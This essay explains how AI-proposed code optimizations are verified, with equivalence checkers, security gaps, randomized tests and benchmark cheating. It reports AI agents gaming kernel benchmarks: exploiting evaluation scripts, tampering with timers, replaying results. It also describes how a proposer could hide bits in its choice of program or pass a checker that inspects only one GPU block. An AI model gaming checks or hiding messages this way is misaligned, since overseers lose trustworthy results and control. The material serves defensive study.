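The checker runs both the Fiat program and the assembly code symbolically, starting from the same symbols, and enters every expression into a shared e-graph. Before entering an expression, it puts the expression into a standard form, for instance by removing brackets from nested sums, dropping added zeros and sorting the terms. In the example above, the Fiat program computes p + q + c, where c is a carry, while the first assembly version computes (q + c) + p. Both have the same standard form, so they end up at the same node. The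 checker accepts the assembly code if each of its outputs is at the same node as the corresponding output of the Fiat program.

Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that programs passing this test are equivalent and that accepted code leaves all other memory untouched. The final theorem refers to the original mathematical program and to a formal description of x86 instructions, but not to e-graphs or symbolic execution, so nobody has to trust those parts. Alive2, by comparison, depends on a large solver that has no such proof. CryptOpt's users still have to trust Coq, the description of the instructions and the step that turns the Coq checker into an executable program.

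### Why the search and the checker fit together

A checker without the rule for reordering sums would have rejected the example above, even though the code was correct. Kuepper and colleagues avoided such rejections by designing the search and the checker together. The search uses only changes that are meant to preserve behaviour, and the checker has the algebra needed to recognize them, so they expect every result to pass.

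CryptOpt checks only the final version, after 200,000 changes, so a rejection would waste a lot of computing time. Searching for and checking all 18 routines took 20–40 hours per machine. The check itself usually took seconds. It took 0.29 seconds for multiplication in Curve25519, a system used for secure web connections, and about five minutes for the slowest routine.

The joint design also kept the checker small enough to prove correct. The checker doesn't have to handle branches, loops or memory references that might overlap, and it rejects any code that contains a jump. An AI system could replace CryptOpt's search, which isn't itself an AI system, without affecting the guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on what wrote the assembly code. But an AI system might use an algebraic trick that the checker has no rule for. The checker would then reject correct code until somebody added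 the rule and proved it.

CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's across ten AMD and Intel processors. Kuepper and colleagues also tried the search on the library that Bitcoin uses, whose assembly code experts had already optimized by hand. The average speedup was only 1.04 times, and the result had no proof because Fiat Cryptography had no program that matched the library's code. According to the *CryptOpt* project page, the verified routines are now part of the Fiat Cryptography project.

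### Volta: comparing programs with many threads

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) applies symbolic execution to *kernels*, the programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs do most of the computing for machine learning, and a kernel runs on many threads at once. A *data race* occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it and nothing fixes the order. The result can then depend on which thread gets there first. Tests can miss a race because the harmful order may be extremely rare.

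The checker, Volta, accepts only kernels whose structure doesn't depend on the data. The number of threads, the sizes of the arrays, every memory address and the outcome of every branch must be known before the kernel runs, so each thread's work is a fixed list of steps. Volta checks these conditions itself and stops with an error if a kernel violates one. Matrix multiplication usually meets them, but sorting doesn't because its branches depend on how the numbers compare.

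Volta runs the threads in turn, each until it finishes or has to wait for others, and records which thread reads or writes which location. Trying every possible order would take far too long, but Driscoll and colleagues proved, with help from the proof assistant Agda, that if one order contains no race, every other order gives the same result.

At the end, Volta has two formulas for each output and has to decide whether they are equal. A typical case is *softmax*, a function in LLMs that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For two numbers, the first share is

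e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂))

FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, first subtracts the larger number M from both:

e^(x₁−M) / (e^(x₁−M) + e^(x₂−M))

Two fractions are equal if multiplying each one's numerator by the other's denominator gives the same product. Here, both products are e^(2x₁−M) + e^(x₁+x₂−M), so the formulas agree.

Volta can settle such questions because of a theorem about sums of the form p₁·e^(h₁) + … + pₘ·e^(hₘ), where every p and h is a polynomial. If no two exponents differ only by a constant, the sum is zero for all inputs only when every p is zero. Volta can therefore subtract one formula from the other, collect the terms with the same exponent and check whether they cancel.

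This makes Volta sound and complete for kernels that meet its structural conditions and use only addition, multiplication and exponentials of polynomials. The completeness proof doesn't cover a softmax applied to another softmax, or the maximum M in FlashAttention. Volta can simplify common uses of a maximum, but it might fail to recognize an unusual one.

Driscoll and colleagues tried Volta on kernels from several sources. An NVIDIA tutorial presents seven increasingly fast kernels for adding up a list. Volta confirmed the first four and found data races in the last three, which relied on groups of threads running in step. NVIDIA no longer supports this as a substitute for explicit synchronization. Volta also confirmed three matrix-multiplication kernels by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and an LLM's kernel for convolution, an operation common in image recognition. The convolution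 kernel ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard library. Checking took milliseconds for the NVIDIA tutorial's kernels, 42–53 seconds for each LLM-written kernel, and about 160 seconds for FlashAttention.

A GPU divides its threads into blocks, and each block computes part of the output. Volta compares only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. A hostile proposer could write a kernel that gives wrong results in every block except the first, and Volta would accept it. One benchmark multiplies matrices with 4,096 rows and columns and uses 4,096 blocks. At roughly 128 seconds per block, checking them all would take about six days on one processor core. The checks are independent, so many cores could share the work, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that the computation required could become prohibitive for very large models.

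### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Volta treats every value as a real number, but GPUs compute in floating point. In the 16-bit format common in machine learning, the largest finite number is 65,504. If a computer using this format calculates 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 from left to right, the first sum is too large, so it stores infinity, and subtracting 60,000 still gives infinity. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 60,000. Volta would prove the two orders equivalent, because they are equal for real numbers.

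The same problem affects softmax. In the 32-bit format, e^x becomes infinity when x is greater than about 88.7. The simple version of softmax then divides infinity by infinity and outputs the error value "not a number". FlashAttention avoids this by subtracting M first. Volta proves that the two versions are equivalent, so an AI system that removed the subtraction to save time would pass the check, even though the change could break a model.

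Driscoll and colleagues use real numbers because they expect a checker for exact floating-point results to reject many heavily optimized kernels. Fast kernels split long sums among threads, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Other tools calculate the largest possible rounding error, but contrived inputs make that error huge, so the bound is a poor guide to the error in normal use. I think real numbers are a sensible choice for finding mistakes in a kernel's logic, but somebody still has to test the rounding separately. Alive2 instead follows the floating-point standard, under which reordering a sum is generally a wrong rewrite.

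### Loops and proofs by an LLM

CryptOpt's checker rejects loops, and Volta handles them only if it can determine the number of passes beforehand. Alive2 accepts loops in general but checks them only up to a bounded number of passes. Suppose a program adds x to a total n times, starting from 0, and the proposer replaces it with one that returns 0 if n is 0 and x otherwise. The new program is correct for n = 0 and n = 1 but wrong for most larger values. A checker that covers only one pass would accept it. A higher bound would catch this error, but the formulas would grow, and an error that appears only after more passes than the bound covers could still get through.

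Lopes and Regehr accepted this weakness because they wanted Alive2 to raise no false alarms. The tradeoff suits compiler developers, since there is no particular reason for their mistakes to lie beyond the bound. It is riskier with an AI system that submits many programs and keeps the fastest one that passes, because skipping loop iterations beyond the bound is an easy way to make a program faster.

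A proof by induction can cover any number of passes through a loop. Trivet, the tool that Liao and colleagues built for LLVM rewrites, uses an LLM to write such proofs and Lean to check them. In one of their examples, the old program divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The new program divides n by a·b and rounds down. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old program gets x = 33 and can subtract 4 eight times. The new program divides 100 by 12 and also gets 8 after rounding down.

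The LLM has to find a statement that stays true throughout the loop. If q is the count so far, this one works:

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋

The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. At the start of the example, q is 0 and ⌊33/4⌋ is 8, so both sides are 8. Each pass through the loop raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1. The loop ends when x is smaller than b. At that point ⌊x/b⌋ is 0, so q equals the new program's answer. The LLM writes this argument in Lean for all permitted values of n, a and b.

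An ordinary program writes the theorem and an outline of the proof, and it proves the cases where the old program has undefined behaviour or returns poison. It leaves gaps where the proof must show that the old and new programs return the same value and that the new one adds no undefined behaviour. The LLM fills these gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts. At the same time, the LLM looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, an ordinary program turns it into a Lean proof that the rewrite is wrong.

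With GPT-5.5 as the LLM, Trivet proved all 74 correct rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Thirty of the correct rewrites had loop-free code and left the width of the numbers open, so each needed only one proof to cover every permitted width. Without the outline, the LLM proved only 47 of the 60 correct loop-free rewrites, at an average cost of $13.23, compared with $1.47 for the same 47 with the outline.

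Trivet's users don't have to trust the LLM, but they do have to trust Lean's kernel and standard axioms, the Lean definitions of LLVM's instructions, and the software that translates the two functions into Lean and states the theorem. Liao and colleagues had to extend the instruction definitions themselves to cover real LLVM rewrites. Trivet handles only integer arithmetic, not memory operations. If the old program has a loop, that loop must have a simple form and the new program must have no loops.

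### When the checker gives no answer

When a solver runs out of time or an LLM fails to find a proof, rejecting the proposal preserves the guarantee but may discard a correct result. For an optimizer, this loss is usually acceptable because the old program still works. It matters more when the proposer is writing a new program, with no old one to fall back on.

Trivet left only one rewrite undecided, which replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x·n. The two differ when n is 0 and x is poison, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The LLM didn't find this case in five attempts. The rewrite was wrong, so the missing answer would have done no harm in a compiler that rejects rewrites without a proof.

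Liao and colleagues measured how many correct rewrites Alive2 fails to prove. They chose 15 correct rewrites that it could prove within ten seconds and 15 that it couldn't. With a limit of two hours each, Alive2 proved all of the first group but only 5 of the second. It therefore failed to prove a third of the correct rewrites, but this rate depends on how many hard cases the set included and would probably be lower for ordinary compiler rewrites. More time doesn't help much, as an earlier study found that raising the limit from one minute to five gave less than 5% more results.

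Some of the cases Alive2 could not prove look easy to a person. One is the rule that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again never gives a result greater than x. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours, because its solver breaks multiplication and division into operations on single bits and so can't use their algebraic properties. Trivet proved it in under six minutes. But on each of the 15 easy rewrites, Alive2 took less than a second and Trivet typically took about eight minutes. It would make sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet only for the cases it can't prove, though users would then have to trust both tools.

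Driscoll and colleagues gave formulas from their 26 benchmarks to Z3, a widely used general solver. It returned "unknown" for three, all versions of FlashAttention. When they added the rule that e^x·e^y equals e^(x+y), Z3 still failed, and took over five minutes instead of three seconds. Volta's specialized method solved all 26.

Specialized checkers have the opposite weakness, because they reject many programs before comparing anything. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey of 2,770 GPU programs in which only 59.5% had memory accesses that were mostly independent of the data and of the program's branches. In another survey, 52 of 76 programs used the same memory locations for every input. These surveys didn't test Volta's exact conditions, but they suggest it would reject a large minority of GPU programs. Machine-learning kernels probably fit better, since their array sizes are usually fixed.

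None of these tools could fully verify the replacement of bubble sort with merge sort. CryptOpt's checker rejects jumps, Volta rejects branches that depend on the data, and Trivet doesn't allow loops in the new program. Alive2 could compare the two programs only up to its loop bound. An AI system that invented merge sort would have to supply its own complete proof, in a proof assistant with definitions that cover both programs.

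## What an equivalence proof does not cover

A proof that merge sort is equivalent to bubble sort shows that the two programs return the same list when given the same input. It doesn't cover how long they take, which memory addresses they read, how much energy they use or what they leave in memory afterwards. This allows a programmer to replace bubble sort with merge sort to save time, but it can be dangerous in a program that handles secrets, because an attacker may learn a secret from any of these properties.

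*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) examines cases where an optimization that is proved correct and implemented without bugs still removes a protection the programmer wrote.

### A password left in memory

One of their examples is a function that reads a password and returns only a hash of it, a scrambled value from which the password is hard to recover. In outline:

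```
hash_password():
    pwd = read a password from the user
    h = hash(pwd)
    fill pwd with zeros
    return h
```

The programmer overwrites `pwd` with zeros because returning from a function doesn't clear its memory. Otherwise, an attacker who obtains a copy of the memory, or exploits a bug elsewhere in the program, could find the password there. But no later instruction reads `pwd`, so compilers class this write as a *dead store*, one that cannot affect the result. GCC deletes dead stores by default when optimization is on, and researchers have proved this deletion correct by several methods. An AI system could propose the same deletion to save time, and a checker that compares only the returned hashes would accept it.

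Moving code can also expose a secret. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 and loads a secret into it only if the user has special privileges. A compiler that treats privileged users as the common case may load the secret first and replace it with 0 for everyone else. The variable still ends up with the right value, but the program now loads the secret into memory for every user.

Undefined behaviour also lets a compiler delete security checks. A programmer might test for overflow in a signed integer by checking whether `x + 100 < x`. That can be true only after an overflow, which C leaves undefined, so the compiler may remove the test. The new program refines the old one but no longer has its safety check. D'Silva and colleagues cite exploitable holes in the Linux kernel that arose from optimizations based on undefined behaviour. People disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues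 explain in *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023) that compiler developers expect programmers to know the language's rules, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

### A comparison that stops early

Suppose a server compares a 16-byte access code `a` from a user with the correct code `b`. Here are two ways to do it:

```
constant(a, b):                        early(a, b):
    diff = 0                               for i = 0 to 15:
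    for i = 0 to 15:                           if a[i] != b[i]:
        diff = diff | (a[i] xor b[i])              return false
    return diff == 0                       return true
```

In `constant`, the `xor` of two bytes is 0 only if they are equal, and the `|` keeps any difference found so far. Both programs return true exactly when all 16 bytes match, so they are equivalent. But `constant` always makes 16 passes, while `early` stops at the first mismatch.

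An attacker who can precisely measure how long `early` takes can find the code one byte at a time. They try the 256 possible values of the first byte, keep the one that takes slightly longer, and move on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Against `constant`, they may need up to 2¹²⁸ guesses, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker would have to repeat each guess against `early`, but they would still need far fewer guesses than against `constant`.

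CryptOpt's checker would reject `early` because it rejects all jumps, but Alive2 has no such rule. Ordinary compilers make changes of this kind. *Breaking Bad* (2024), a study of cryptographic libraries, found that compilers recognize certain arithmetic patterns and replace them with branches or memory accesses that depend on secrets. The problem appeared with every compiler, optimization level and type of processor in the study, though less often on mainstream processors. Some of the affected libraries had formal proofs that they were free of such leaks.

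Even replacing a multiplication with a shift can create a timing leak. In one of D'Silva and colleagues' examples, a program branches on a secret, and each branch does one multiplication and one addition so that both take about the same time. The compiler replaces the multiplication by 15 in one branch with a shift and a subtraction. In the other, it computes 2 · 15 + 3 in advance and stores 33. The running time can now reveal which branch ran, and so something about the secret.

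### Proving that a change preserves security

Compiler proofs usually model the program's variables but not the machine underneath. In the usual model of C, a function's local variables disappear when it returns, but real memory keeps their values until something overwrites them. D'Silva and colleagues argue that the existing proof methods would work if the model included whatever an attacker can observe.

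Two programs are *observationally equivalent* if, for every run of either one, the other has a run that gives the attacker the same observations. If the attacker observes only the returned hash, the password function is equivalent to the version that doesn't write the zeros. If the attacker also observes the memory afterwards, they are not equivalent. `constant` and `early` also stop being equivalent if the attacker observes how long they take to run.

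Requiring identical observations would rule out most optimizations, since any speedup changes the time. A more practical requirement is that the new program doesn't leak secrets that the old one protected. For timing, write L_P(u, s) for the list of branches and memory addresses that program P uses when it runs on public input u and secret s. Cryptographers call P *constant-time* if

L_P(u, s) = L_P(u, s′) for all u, s and s′

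This holds for `constant` but not for `early`, whose list ends at the first mismatch. A compiler preserves the property if it turns every constant-time program into another constant-time program. The compiled program's list may be shorter than the original's, as long as it doesn't depend on the secret.

An ordinary equivalence proof can't show that a compiler preserves the constant-time property, because it compares a run of the old program with a run of the new one, while the property concerns two runs of the same program. Preservation therefore needs a separate proof. Barthe and others have given one for a version of CompCert and another for an older version of the compiler for Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code. *The Jasmin Compiler Preserves Cryptographic Security* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has maintained the Jasmin proof.

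For dead stores, it makes sense to prove the transformation secure in advance, because checking each result afterwards is hard. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a checker can decide in polynomial time whether a removal was correct. Deciding whether the removal introduced a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for finite-state programs, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist, and the problem is undecidable for programs in general. They instead designed a cautious removal method, which may keep some stores that would be safe to delete, and proved that it adds no leaks. They also found that for several other compiler transformations, security does follow from correctness.

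Programmers have workarounds, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory` function, which erases memory using writes that the compiler must keep. C's `volatile` keyword can also protect a store, but D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers often misuse it and that compilers have handled it incorrectly.

### Jasmin and ML-KEM

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues proved that the current Jasmin compiler preserves a different security property. They applied the result to ML-KEM, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. NIST, the US standards institute, standardized ML-KEM in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers.

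Cryptographers define the security of such a method, called IND-CCA, through a game. The attacker receives a public key, an encrypted message that contains a secret key, and a second key. The second key is either the one in the message or a random one, and the attacker has to guess which. Before guessing, the attacker may have any other encrypted message opened. The attacker's *advantage* measures how much better they do than by guessing at random. For a source program P, its compiled version Q and any attacker A, the theorem is

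advantage of A against P = advantage of A against Q

The 2025 version of the proof covered the 25 front-end passes of the compiler's 30, including inlining, loop unrolling and dead code elimination. It left out the five back-end passes, which turn loops into jumps and produce the assembly code. A 2026 revision covers the back-end too, so the theorem now applies to the assembly code. In 2024, a larger team including Arranz-Olmos and Barthe had proved a limit on any attacker's advantage against the Jasmin source of ML-KEM, assuming a certain mathematical problem is hard. The same limit now holds for the compiled program.

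The compiler's earlier correctness proof covered only runs that end. ML-KEM draws random numbers until it has enough suitable ones, so it finishes with probability 1 but has no fixed limit on the number of draws. The new proof shows that the source and the assembly request the same random bytes and return matching results. Every outcome, including a successful attack, therefore has the same probability in both, so no compiler pass needs a separate security argument.

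The theorem requires, among other things, that the source program set every element of the arrays it returns. An element left unset has no defined value in Jasmin, but in assembly it would contain whatever was in memory before, possibly part of a secret.

The proof works because the attacker in this game sees only results. It would still hold if dead code elimination deleted an instruction that erases a key, because the attacker doesn't see leftover memory. The attacker doesn't see running time either. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues plan to deal with side channels separately, by checking the assembly code.

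### What a free choice can carry

Equivalence also leaves a proposer room to hide a message in its choice of program. Suppose N different programs would pass the checker and the proposer picks one. A reader who knows all N programs can distinguish at most N messages by the pick. Since b bits can represent 2ᵇ messages, the choice can carry at most

b = log₂ N

bits. If a program has 20 places where `a + b` and `b + a` would do equally well, and the choices are independent, then N = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 and the limit is 20 bits. Seven such programs could carry a 128-bit encryption key. This matters if the proposer has seen something confidential and an outsider can read its programs, and covert channels out of a sandbox raise the same concern.

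One defence is a *canonical form*. After the check, ordinary software rewrites the program in a standard way, for instance by sorting the terms of every sum and renaming the variables in order of appearance. All 1,048,576 versions then become the same text, so the choice between them carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. No software can do this for all equivalent programs, because comparing the standard forms would then decide equivalence, which is impossible in general. A canonical form therefore removes only the choices its designers covered, and it may undo choices that made the program faster.

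The other defence is a fixed selection rule, such as choosing the program with the lowest score under a set formula and breaking ties alphabetically. Ordinary software has to apply the rule, and the proposer must not control which programs that software considers. An e-graph built by ordinary software with fixed rules and limits meets this condition. LGuess doesn't, because an LLM influences which expressions survive from one phase to the next.

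### Ruling out attacks that nobody listed

Adam Chlipala, one of the researchers behind CryptOpt, argues that a proof of correctness can rule out attackers taking over a program, even if nobody foresaw their methods. Suppose a proof shows that a program meets its specification in every run, whatever an attacker sends it, and that the specification forbids at least one thing that injected code could do. An attacker who could inject code could make the program do the forbidden thing. That would contradict the proof, so no attacker can inject code. The specification doesn't need to mention buffer overflows or any other technique.

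His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. A specification that requires only that outputs be positive is enough to exclude code injection, because injected code could return 0. The same reasoning applies to an untrusted proposer. If it hides a trigger that makes the program break its specification on one input, there is no valid proof that the program meets the specification, although tests would probably miss the trigger.

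The argument doesn't help with the password or the access code, because the attacker can get either one without changing what the program does. The password function returns the right hash while the attacker reads the leftover password. With `early`, the server correctly rejects every wrong guess and accepts the right code once the attacker has worked it out. Chlipala acknowledges that specifications can overlook timing leaks. If the specification includes the constant-time condition, a proof will exclude every attack, known or unknown, that depends on branches or memory addresses.

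The proof also needs a realistic model of the machine. D'Silva and colleagues point out that the usual model of C keeps code and data apart, while real computers hold both in the same memory. An attack that overwrites code can't occur in that model, so a proof based on it doesn't show that real computers are safe from such an attack.

### Specifications that allow only one answer

A specification that excludes code injection may still leave the proposer far too much freedom. A service that answers every request with 7 satisfies the requirement of positive outputs. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a programming language that rules this out. The programmer writes only a specification. An LLM then writes the program and its proofs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, and must also prove that the specification allows just one output for each valid input:

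pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂

Here pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and q(x, o) means that the specification allows output o for input x. A second proof shows that at least one output exists. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. If the programmer forgot the first requirement, both 9 and 10 would be acceptable for the list 3, 9, and the proof that only one output is allowed would fail.

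This requirement stops a program from hiding messages in its outputs. An empty Sudoku grid has about 6.7 × 10²¹ solutions, so a solver that could return any of them could hide 72 bits in its answer. Henniger and colleagues' Sudoku specification requires the solution that comes first in numerical order, so only one answer is valid. But the LLM can still choose among different program texts, so the 20 choices between `a + b` and `b + a` remain.

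An equivalence proof also does not cover running time or memory use. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both completed all 256 required proofs and implementations for three specifications. After one round of optimization, Claude's Sudoku solver finished the hardest set of puzzles in 0.13 seconds and Astra's in 47.84 seconds. Astra's first version of a file compressor passed the verifier but ran out of stack memory and crashed on all three inputs in the speed test.

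Both `constant` and `early` satisfy the specification "return true exactly when the two codes are equal", which allows only one answer for each input. Djinnlang would therefore accept either. It would also accept the password function without the zeros, since the leftover password isn't part of the output. Henniger and colleagues expect highly timing-sensitive cryptographic code to remain out of scope, and they warn that an LLM could write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs. They suggest letting programmers specify limits on running time. An upper limit would catch the slow code but not `early`, which leaks the access code by finishing too soon.

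## Testing when there is no equivalence check

If no checker can prove two programs equivalent, engineers can run both on test inputs and compare the outputs. For some kinds of programs, random tests give a guarantee nearly as strong as a proof. For ordinary code the guarantee is much weaker, and it weakens further when an AI system submits many programs and engineers keep the fastest one that passes.

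### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Suppose an untrusted program multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C. Multiplying A and B again to check C takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. A check named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds takes about 3n²:

1. Once C has arrived, pick a vector r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Compute B·r, then A·(B·r).
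3. Compute C·r, and accept C if the two results agree.

For n = 4,096, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. A correct C always passes. Here is a C with one wrong entry:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     AB = 19 22     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8          43 50         43 51
```

With r = (0, 1), A·(B·r) is (22, 50) and C·r is (22, 51), so the check rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both products are (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error.

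For matrices of any size, the check catches a wrong C at least half the time. Let D be AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. The i-th number in D·r is d·rⱼ + k, where k depends only on the other entries of r. It equals k if rⱼ is 0 and k + d if rⱼ is 1. Since d isn't zero, k and k + d can't both be zero, so at least one of the two choices for rⱼ reveals the error, whatever the other entries are.

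Twenty independent rounds miss a wrong C with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For n = 4,096, they take 68 times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, the checker has to allow small differences, so it can miss errors smaller than that allowance.

Freivalds' check covers only the product it is run on. The program that computed that product may get the next one wrong, so the check has to run every time.

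### Covering every input: the Schwartz–Zippel bound

The random test for polynomials described earlier covers every input at once, but only for programs with a single input. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends it to any number of inputs. If two programs compute different polynomials, their difference has total degree d, and the checker picks each input independently from a set S of |S| numbers, then

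probability of missing the difference ≤ d/|S|

Suppose a proposer wrongly simplifies (x + y)² to x² + y², and the checker does its arithmetic modulo 101. The difference, 2xy, has degree d = 2. It is zero only when x or y is 0, which is true of 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs (1.97%). The bound is 2/101 (1.98%). A larger prime would make both figures much smaller.

The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. With one input, a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. With more inputs, let k be the highest power of the first input, x₁, in the difference. The coefficient of x₁ᵏ is a polynomial in the other inputs, of degree at most d − k. By induction, random values for the other inputs make this coefficient zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, the difference is a polynomial of degree k in x₁, and a random x₁ makes it zero with probability at most k/|S|. The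 two bounds add up to d/|S|.

Before testing, the checker needs an upper limit on d, which it can calculate from the code. Adding two polynomials never gives a degree above the larger of their degrees, and multiplying them adds their degrees. Twenty squarings in a row can turn x into a polynomial of degree 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. With the prime 2,147,483,647, the chance that one test misses a difference is then at most about 1 in 2,048. Three independent tests lower that bound to about 1 in 8.6 billion.

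A single `if` can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a program returns x·x for every x except 12,345, where it returns 0. Modulo a large prime p, its difference from x·x is zero for p − 1 of the p possible inputs. A nonzero polynomial with that many zeros has a degree of at least p − 1, so the bound on the chance that a random test misses the difference is no better than (p − 1)/p, almost 1. The checker therefore has to confirm that a program belongs to a restricted class before it can rely on the tests.

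*Mirage* (2024) applies this to tensor programs, which do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Mirage searches for faster GPU versions of a program by changing how kernels, blocks of threads and single threads divide the work. It then compares each new version with the original on random inputs from a finite field, a number system such as the integers modulo a prime. The paper proves that the method for polynomials extends to a restricted class of tensor programs called LAX, and that more tests can make the probability of error as small as the user likes. For general programs, such tests guarantee very little, so Mirage optimizes each LAX part of a program separately and combines the best versions. Like Volta, Mirage does not account for floating-point rounding, because arithmetic in a finite field is exact.

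### What n passed tests show

With unrestricted code, a test can only estimate how often the program fails. If it fails on a fraction q of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This is 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a program passes n tests in a row, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The limit is 1% after 300 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. At 0.1%, a program that runs a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. A limit of one in a billion would take three billion tests.

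This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the tests use numbers between 0 and 1, they give no bound for negative numbers. They also don't protect against an attacker, who will look for inputs that fail instead of drawing them at random.

"95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. This is easy to confuse with the share of passing programs whose failure rate is within the bound, which also depends on how many of the tested programs were bad.

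### Why search makes tests weaker

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, and the tests pass all the correct programs and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 109 programs pass, and 9 of them are wrong. If correctness had no effect on speed, the fastest program that passed would be wrong about 8% of the time.

But leaving out part of a calculation usually makes a program faster. If every wrong program is faster than every right one, the fastest program that passes the tests is wrong whenever at least one wrong program passes. If the 900 results are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or 99.99%.

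Wrong programs could make up 90% of a pool. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vaschilenko et al., 2026) cites error rates of 10% to 90% for LLM-optimized code, depending on the model and the prompt. The paper's own system counts a program as correct if it passes all its tests, which are written by an LLM.

Stricter tests reduce the chance that a wrong program gets through, but searching more candidates raises it again. If the tests let through only 0.01% of wrong programs, the chance that at least one of the 900 gets through falls to about 9%. With 100,000 candidates and the same share of wrong ones, the chance is back to 99.99%.

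The checks for matrix products and polynomials are much more reliable when many candidates are tried, because their chance of error has a known bound, unlike that of ordinary tests. If each wrong candidate passes with probability at most δ, the chance that any of N candidates passes wrongly is at most Nδ. For 1,000 candidates and a δ of one in a billion, that is one in a million. The checker has to draw fresh random inputs for each candidate, since a proposer could learn about reused inputs by seeing which of its programs fail.

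Keeping the fastest candidate that passes the tests is nonetheless normal practice. *CudaForge* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents that writes GPU kernels, reports the fastest passing kernel for each of 250 tasks. The same selection effect is a risk for agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions with the best benchmark scores.

### Fast kernels that didn't do the work

Those 250 tasks come from KernelBench, a popular benchmark in which an LLM receives a PyTorch program and writes a faster kernel for it. The company Sakana AI built the AI CUDA Engineer to write such kernels. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs.) In February 2025, a user on X reported that the system had achieved a 100-fold speedup by exploiting the evaluation script. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, attribute the result to reused memory from the reference program. Lange,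 Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, later documented kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50–120 times, and built a stricter benchmark in response.

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared their own system on 59 problems with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. They reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed, and if it gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. This makes sense because kernels that cheat tend to be among the fastest.

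NVIDIA found similar problems while building its own benchmark of 235 kernel tasks. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, flagged and rejected 589 submissions by their AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The main categories were:

| Kind of cheating | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 259 |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 |
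| Hiding work from the timer | 100 |
| Replaying results from an earlier run | 67 |

An equivalence proof wouldn't stop all of these exploits. A kernel that hides work from the timer may return the right numbers, but its reported speed is false. Lin and colleagues use automatic checks and an LLM that reads the code, but people still review every kernel that might become the new standard for speed, because new exploits keep appearing.

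### Hidden tests and what got past them

KernelBench's standard tests draw most input numbers from between 0 and 1. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They gave seven LLMs five attempts at each problem. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one LLM wrote a kernel that passed the standard tests and failed the hidden ones.

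The negative inputs exposed the most failures, largely because some kernels used shortcuts that work only for positive numbers. One of these kernels had the highest speedup in the benchmark, 374 times.

Other failures look like ordinary mistakes. One kernel calculated variance, which measures how spread out a list of numbers is, as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic. For 10,000 and 10,001, it gives 100,010,000.5 minus 100,010,000.25, or 0.25. But in the common 32-bit format, both values round to 100,010,000, so the result is 0. In the benchmark, the formula was accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1 but failed when Zhang and colleagues tripled those inputs.

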